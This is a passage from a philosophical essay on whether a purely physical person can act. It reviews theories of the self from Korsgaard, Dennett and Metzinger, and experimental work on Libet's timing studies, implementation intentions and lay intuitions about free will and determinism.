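This answer will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether Ana in fact does anything, but Korsgaard's argument about the body does not depend on it. An observer can check whether the parts of a person work together. Even in split-brain patients they usually do. When one half of the brain turns the neck, the other half feels the tug and looks too. So an observer can see the unity that Ana needs in order to act, which is also necessary from her own point of view.

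For Korsgaard, then, agency requires no further entity, but a system that treats itself as one must govern itself by reasons that it counts as its own, not merely call itself "I". She allows for simpler cases, such as a hunting animal that knows in a practical way what it is doing as it stalks its prey, though its attention is on the smell and the grass and not on itself. In *Ego-less Agency*, Cummiskey thinks that Kantian autonomy conflicts with the Buddhist denial of a self, and he holds that agency can consist in responding to the dharma, roughly the way things are and the path to living by it. If he is right, Ana could act well by responding to the merits of the motion without regarding any principle as an expression of herself.

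### A character in a story and a model in a brain

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Daniel Dennett (1992) says nobody will ever find a self in a brain, and he compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. If someone sticks chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity jumps to a new position without passing through the points in between. Yet a lamp's centre of gravity helps explain why the lamp doesn't tip over. Dennett thinks a self is a similar abstraction, the central character in the story that a person and those around her tell to make sense of what she does.

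Dennett argues that such a story doesn't need a real self to tell it. He imagines a robot that has no consciousness but rolls around printing the adventures of someone called Gilbert, which match what happens to the robot. He thinks that human brains produce their stories in a similar way, and that the unity of these stories partly hides a lack of unity underneath. Split-brain patients are sometimes asked to name an object that they can feel only with the left hand. Touch signals from that hand go to the right half of the brain, but the left half controls speech. When the object was a pencil, some patients pressed the point into the palm. Pain signals reach both halves, so the speaking half could start to guess, and soon the patient announced the answer as if one mind had known it.

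Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, denies that calling the self a fiction makes it a mistake. He puts selves in the same class as dollars, poems and software, which have no material of their own but depend on material things. Agency is still a difficulty, because a centre of gravity does not push anything. The lamp stays upright because of how its mass is distributed. If Ana were only the central character of her story, she could not lift an arm. Dennett can say that the human being lifts it, and that the story is part of how she controls herself, as when she votes for the motion because she thinks of herself as someone who keeps her promises.

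But Ana may also tell herself that she voted to save money when she really wanted to please the chair. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks that Dennett only partly realized the potential of his analogy, and proposes that the self is a centre of psychological gravity instead. If her actual beliefs and desires fixed the centre, it would not move whenever she flattered herself, and it would be more useful for explaining what she did.

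Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, gives the starkest version of the third claim. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) says that there are no selves in the world. Organisms do exist, and some of them have a self-model, an inner representation of the whole organism that includes its bodily sensations, emotions and thoughts. He calls the model "transparent" because the organism cannot recognize it as a model. So when Ana listens to a debate, she experiences being there rather than a picture of herself listening.

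Dennett's self is an abstraction that interpreters use, while Metzinger's self-model is a brain process that scientists can investigate. The self-model allows an organism to represent itself in relation to other things, for example as someone who is now deciding to get up and fetch some juice, and to use this information flexibly to control what it does. Without something like it, Ana could hardly tell whether the raised hand was hers or her neighbour's.

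The self Metzinger rejects is an unchanging essence, or an indivisible thing that could exist on its own, so his denial is less drastic than it sounds. Ana is an organism, so she exists, and his theory allows that organisms can raise their hands. If we use "self" for a living thing that represents and governs itself as a whole, then Ana is a self. On his theory, her agency requires an organized system that models itself as a single system, and the model can support her agency even though it leads her to think she is something simpler and more permanent than she is.

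Closer To Truth's *Metzinger's No-Self Representational Theory of Subjectivity* quotes a later claim of his, from 2015, that may seem more threatening. It describes conscious thought as an unintentional form of inner behaviour. Ana does not choose most of her thoughts. During the debate, for instance, the treasurer's remark about the savings simply comes back to her. But she could not choose every thought before having it, since she would already have to think of it to choose it. For her to act for a reason, the remark must be able to change her vote once it has come to mind, and that does not require a further self who decides what to remember.

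## Experiments on intentions and on what people find threatening

Ana does not choose most of the thoughts that come to her during the debate, and some neuroscientists have concluded that she does not consciously choose to raise her hand either. They think her brain starts the movement and she becomes aware of intending it a moment later. If so, her conscious intention plays no part in producing the movement, which Nahmias calls bypassing. Physicalism does not imply bypassing, but it could still happen in human brains, and only experiments can tell us whether it does.

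### Libet's clock

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues asked students to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students said where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage over the brain's motor areas. When students had not planned the movement, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but the wish they reported came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet inferred that the brain had started the act about a third of a second before the person knew of it, though he thought people could still veto the movement.

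Some people go further than Libet and conclude that conscious intentions do nothing. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The readiness potential begins before people are aware of intending to move.
2. So their brains have already decided to move before they are aware of it.
3. So the conscious intention does not help to cause the movement.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. An early brain event could cause the conscious intention, which could then cause the movement. Alternatively, the early activity might be the intention itself forming. Ana would then act on her intention but become aware of it a fraction of a second after it formed.

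Step 2 does not follow from step 1 either, because something can precede a movement without being a decision to make it. In 2010 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller played people a tone and asked them to decide when they heard it whether to tap a key. The electrical activity before the decision was no stronger when they went on to tap than when they did not. Such activity is a poor candidate for the cause of the movement under the difference-making test, because it occurs whether or not the movement follows.

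Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered an explanation in 2012. They supposed that activity in the motor areas, x, drifts up and down, and that a movement starts when x crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is random noise, and c sets the size of that noise. Without the noise, x would settle at I/k, just below the threshold, so the noise determines exactly when the person moves.

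The readiness potential is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. If they did this with the walks of a dog wandering about on a beach, lining them up at the moments when it stepped into the sea, the average would show the dog getting steadily closer to the water in the seconds before, even if it had never been heading there. Averaging random drifts that all end at the threshold also produces a smooth build-up. In the model, the brain commits to moving only when x crosses the threshold, at about the time when Libet's students reported the wish to move. Schurger and his colleagues tested this by interrupting people who were waiting to move with a click and asking them to respond to it at once. As the model predicts, the voltage had already drifted toward movement before the fastest responses, but not before the slowest.

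Unlike Ana, Libet's students also had no reason to choose one option over another, since any moment to move was as good as the next, so it is not surprising if noise determined when they moved. Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik (2019) had 18 people choose between pairs of charities by pressing a key. In some trials the choice could decide which charity received $1,000, and in others both would get the same amount regardless. A readiness potential preceded the choices that made no difference but was absent before those that did. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Libet's findings may not extend to decisions like Ana's.

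She could probably also stop her arm quite late. In a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, people tried to press a pedal before a computer monitoring their readiness potentials turned on a stop light. They could still cancel if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, so the build-up does not commit a person to moving.

Even Libet's timing result is less secure than its fame suggests. Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese pooled Libet-style experiments in 2021 and found a similar overall pattern. But only six studies had measured the interval between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the estimate of that interval was very uncertain.

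A brain-scanning study that John-Dylan Haynes's group published in 2008 seems more dramatic. It found patterns of brain activity that predicted which of two buttons people would press, seven to ten seconds before they pressed it. Nahmias notes in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that the predictions were only about ten percentage points better than chance. Activity that predicts the choice correctly 60 percent of the time might reflect a slight leaning toward one button, and it leaves much of the choice to be settled by the later decision.

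In an experiment on the feeling of acting, published in 2004, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues had people watch themselves in a mirror while someone behind them put their own arms forward where the watcher's arms would normally be. The watchers felt slightly more in control of the arms if they heard an instruction just before the arms carried it out. Wegner thought that the experience of willing is an inference we make when a fitting thought precedes a movement, and that it does not cause the movement. But even with the instructions, people's ratings of control stayed below the middle of the scale. Nahmias also pointed out that people sometimes seem to see things that are not there or miss things in front of them, yet nobody concludes from this that sight has nothing to do with what is there.

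### What plans do

The timing experiments measure when an intention occurs. A more direct way to find out whether intentions matter is to change them and see what people do. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers ran an experiment with more than 287,000 voters. Some received a phone call encouraging them to vote. Others received a call that added questions about when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Encouragement alone had no detectable effect, but the call with questions raised turnout by about four percentage points among the people it reached.

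Psychologists call a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y" an implementation intention. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006, with more than 8,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. This means a typical person who had formed a plan did better at reaching the goal than about three quarters of those who had not. A 2024 analysis by Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The true figures may be lower, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, but the effect also appears in a very large field experiment, so it is probably real.

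Simply wanting something more strongly has less effect. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran examined 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions, for instance to exercise or to use condoms. A change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. People often fail to do what they intend, but on average changing their intentions changes what they do.

These studies show intentions making a difference in List and Menzies's sense. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so the groups differed systematically only in what the experimenters had said to them. Epiphenomenalists would still attribute the effects entirely to the voters' brains, as they would after any experiment on the mind. But Libet's interpreters claimed to have evidence that intentions in particular come too late to cause actions. The studies of plans are evidence against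 that claim, since people formed their plans consciously, often days before they acted.

### The planet Erta

Most people who worry that they are only atoms have never heard of the readiness potential. Nahmias suspected that reductive descriptions of the mind worry them more than determinism does. To test this, he asked students to imagine Erta, a planet whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. In one version, Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision and action. In the other, Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause them. Both versions trace these causes back to earlier events, so both are deterministic.

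Of the students who read about brain chemistry, 18 percent (4 of 22) said that Ertans can act of their own free will, compared with 72 percent (18 of 25) of those who read about thoughts and plans. Similar percentages, 19 and 77, said that Ertans deserve credit or blame. If people found determinism itself threatening, the two versions should have troubled them about equally.

Nahmias analysed the answers of only 49 students, so the percentages are rough. With 4 out of 22, for example, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percent. The two versions also differed in that one mentioned the Ertans' physical environment and the other their upbringing.

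He had left out students who failed comprehension questions about the story. About a third of those who read the chemistry version failed, and 75 percent of these said that Ertans have free will. Many reasoned that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes cannot explain everything we do. These students seem to have rejected the story because they were sure that people like us are free. Counting all the students who failed would roughly double the 18 percent, but it would still be only about half the figure for the other version. So the difference between the versions is probably real, but smaller than in the original results.

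Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that a larger study, published by Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran in 2007, found the same pattern. Participants were significantly more willing to attribute free will and responsibility to people whose actions came from psychological states than to people whose actions came from neural states.

### Universe A

Other experiments seemed to show that determinism does frighten people. Nichols and Knobe's *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007) described a Universe A, in which past events completely cause everything that happens, and a Universe B, in which human decisions are the one exception. More than 90 percent of participants said our universe is more like B. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 percent said no. But when the researchers asked other participants about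 a man in Universe A who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72 percent said he was fully responsible.

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, thought that many people who denied responsibility had misunderstood determinism. They asked participants whether, in Universe A, what a person believes or wants has "no effect on what they end up being caused to do." Most people who read the abstract description agreed. Most people who read about particular agents disagreed, and they were more likely to say that the agents were free and responsible. Agreeing is a mistake, because if a person's desires cause her actions, they have an effect on what she does. Murray and Nahmias concluded that people who seem to find determinism threatening are usually afraid of bypassing, the idea that their beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do.

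This explanation has two weaknesses. Someone might agree that beliefs have "no effect" because they think only the distant past really decides anything, which would be an objection to determinism and not a misunderstanding of it. People might also first decide that nobody in Universe A is free and then infer that beliefs do nothing there. A later statistical analysis found that this order fitted such answers better than the reverse.

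Nahmias and Thompson generalize their idea as the causal competition principle, which holds that people are reluctant to hold someone responsible for behaviour they think was fully caused by things other than the person's reasons or reasoning. This would explain the results from Erta. The neuroscientists' story explains every action completely without mentioning reasons, so readers infer that reasons play no part. Kim makes the same inference, but readers make it quickly and without his argument. It is a natural inference for readers who have no idea how a reason could be a pattern of neural activity.

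### Jill's brain scanner

If this is right, people should find physical causes less threatening when a story about them leaves room for reasons. Nahmias and Thompson asked 147 students to imagine that a woman, Jill, wears a scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict everything she will think or decide, with perfect accuracy and before she is aware of it, but they cannot alter anything. They predict how she will vote in an election, and they also predict her attempt to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. The story ends by saying that all human mental activity is entirely based on brain activity.

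Among the 122 students in the analysis, 91 percent agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will. About 85 percent agreed that she caused her vote, and 87 percent that what she did was up to her. Only 21 percent thought that her reasons had no effect, and they were more likely than the others to doubt that she was free. Two thirds accepted that such a scanner would show that particular brain states cause every decision. So most of these students thought both that Jill's brain caused her vote and that Jill did.

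In a variant with 166 participants, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's brain activity without her noticing, and they did so for one of her votes. About 80 percent then said that she lacked free will in casting that vote, and 59 percent said that her reasons played no role in it. So people do not call everyone free whatever the story says. Even for the vote that the neuroscientists left alone, the share who said she had free will fell from 91 to 74 percent, apparently because someone could have interfered. As with Malcolm's technician, what troubles people is a rival agent who might overrule Jill. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter 2014) reports experiments of this kind, with similar results when the story stressed physicalism and when mind-readers replaced the scanner.

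People's reactions also depend on how scientists describe their findings. In Nahmias's pilot study, 152 people read about an imaginary brain-scanning experiment in which researchers predicted which courses students would choose. Some read a headline saying that free will is an illusion, and the fictional scientist compared conscious experience to watching a play. Others read a headline saying that neuroscientists had discovered how free will works. The experiment was the same in both versions, but 63 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second thought it provided evidence against free will.

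### Do people secretly believe in something more?

Knobe, in *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*, reads the evidence differently. He thinks people ordinarily picture the self as a monarch who listens to beliefs and desires as advisers and then decides, without anything causing the decision. On this picture, a person in Universe A would not be acting at all, because earlier events would have caused what she did. It would therefore make sense for people to say that her beliefs have no effect, since they mean by this that she does not act for reasons. Knobe suggests that people still blame the murderer in Universe A because, when they hear about a particular person, they go back to picturing a free self, regardless of the causes described in the story.

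The Jill case is a problem for this view. About 80 percent of the students thought that her scanner could one day exist. Of those who doubted it, most mentioned obstacles such as the brain's complexity or the cost, a few said that mind-reading was impossible, and none mentioned a soul. In a separate, largely religious sample of 330 Americans, 82 percent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, yet only 30 percent agreed that people without immaterial souls would lack free will. Nahmias and Thompson conclude that most people are "theory-lite", meaning that they are sure people make choices but have no firm view about what choices consist of. Another of Nahmias's experiments supports this. He asked 99 students whether everything would happen again in the same way if the universe started over from the same conditions, and only 9 said that a lightning strike would recur but human choices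 would not.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people who call Jill free are tacitly changing the story by giving her an open future. They did not claim that people also give her a soul. In their first experiment, 94 percent of those who read about the scanner said that Jill voted freely. Of these, 69 percent also said that she could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity had occurred, and 84 percent said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice.

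Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look. In the story, Jill sometimes changes her mind and the scientists predict it, so someone who says she could have done so here might mean only that the scanner would then have shown something different. Rose and his colleagues anticipated this, and in a later experiment about pressing a button they asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still have used the other hand. The average answer was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, which means many people did assume something that the story rules out.

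Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, tested the point on a much larger scale, analysing the answers of 1,296 people. Some read about a supercomputer that deduces, twenty years before Jeremy's birth, that he will rob a bank. Others read about a universe that starts over again and again and always turns out the same. In some versions a robot took the person's place, and some were abstract and described no particular act. Two thirds of the participants thought that such scenarios were impossible. The researchers then asked what the chances were that Jeremy would do something different. The correct answer is zero, but half of those who read about a particular act, and about two thirds of those who read an abstract version, gave a higher number. These were the people most likely to grant free will:

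| Chance of acting differently | Granted free will, particular act | Granted free will, abstract version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 27 percent | 13 percent |
| Above zero | 52 percent | 45 percent |

The figures in the table include the robot versions. Among people who read about a human and answered zero, 39 percent said he was free. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that far fewer people think freedom is compatible with determinism than Nahmias's earlier studies suggested.

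I think the 39 percent figure is too low. In their own analysis, judging Jeremy free led people to think that he might act differently, with no sign of influence in the other direction. If so, leaving out everyone who gave him a chance of acting differently leaves out many people because they judged him free. The same thing happened on a smaller scale on Erta, where the students who failed the checks were mostly those who insisted on free will. A comprehension check removes people at random only if understanding the story is unrelated to the answer, and in this subject the two are closely related.

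In the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) argues that researchers should stop rewriting the stories in their experiments to get more sensible answers and accept that people have extreme views about determinism. People say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs, but that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

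The psychologist Sam Murray replied that many people contradict themselves. In a study he ran with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, a sizeable share agreed both that a person would do something no matter what and that there was at least a slight chance he would not. Murray suspects that people who have not studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions about it, just as philosophers do. If Murray is right, we can learn little about what people believe from surveys about deterministic universes, because people have no settled belief to report. This objection is weaker against the comparison between the two versions of Erta, because both are deterministic and any confusion about determinism should affect both. Students may still have found one version easier to accept than the other.

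Students' views about Jill bear on why "I am only atoms" sounds so alarming, though they don't settle whether Ana acts. Many people take the sentence to mean that what they think and want makes no difference.

### Whether the belief changes conduct

People sometimes worry that a purely physical view of human beings is dangerous even if it is true. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave 30 students one of two passages from Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. One claimed that scientists now recognise free will as an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did twenty arithmetic problems in their heads on a computer with a supposed fault, which made it show the answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let about 14 answers appear, compared with about 10 for the others. In a second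 experiment, students who had read statements against free will paid themselves more for a test they marked themselves.

The finding became famous but has not held up. Laboratories in Many Labs 5, a joint project to repeat earlier experiments, reran the arithmetic experiment with 621 people. Some got materials close to the original and others got an improved version with a clearer text. Neither version changed how much people believed in free will or how much they cheated. Because the passages did not change participants' beliefs, this result does not show whether changing them would affect cheating. But participants who already believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat. Nadelhoffer and other colleagues reported in 2020 that five further attempts to repeat the finding, four of them registered in advance, were also largely unsuccessful.

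Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in a 2022 meta-analysis. Texts and videos against free will weakened people's belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 39th percentile. After correcting for the tendency of small and successful studies to dominate the published record, the researchers found little evidence that the change in belief affected how people behaved or judged others.

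Having people read a passage for a few minutes may be too weak a test. Someone who has believed for years that she never really does anything might live differently, and experiments like these could not detect that. Nearly all of them also concern free will, so they provide little evidence about people who accept that they are physical and still think they make decisions.

An effect on punishment also seemed likely. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had read Crick's passage against free will recommended about five years in prison for a fatal beating, while others recommended about ten. But when Genschow and colleagues gave texts against free will to 87 professional judges, the judges believed in free will less but recommended the same sentences as before. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) also found that changing people's general belief in free will had no effect on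 their moral judgments. Their judgments depended instead on whether they thought the particular person had been capable of choosing. This fits the difference between Jill's two votes, since the neuroscientists who altered her brain took a particular choice away from her.

Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, tested the phrase "my brain made me do it" more directly. They asked people to judge Jim, who had hit a man with his car and was accused of intending to kill him. Everyone read that a brain area associated with aggression was unusually active in Jim. Some then read that his brain "makes him have aggressive feelings" more often than most people, and others read only that he has such feelings more often. In the first experiment, with 609 people, those who read the "makes him" version rated him slightly less guilty (4.28 against 4.56 on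 a seven-point scale) but recommended similar sentences. An experiment with a different story and 1,794 people found no effect on guilt, and neither did an exact repeat of the original with 1,810. Describing Jim and his brain as if they were two people is a confusion, but it did not reliably lead readers to judge him less guilty.
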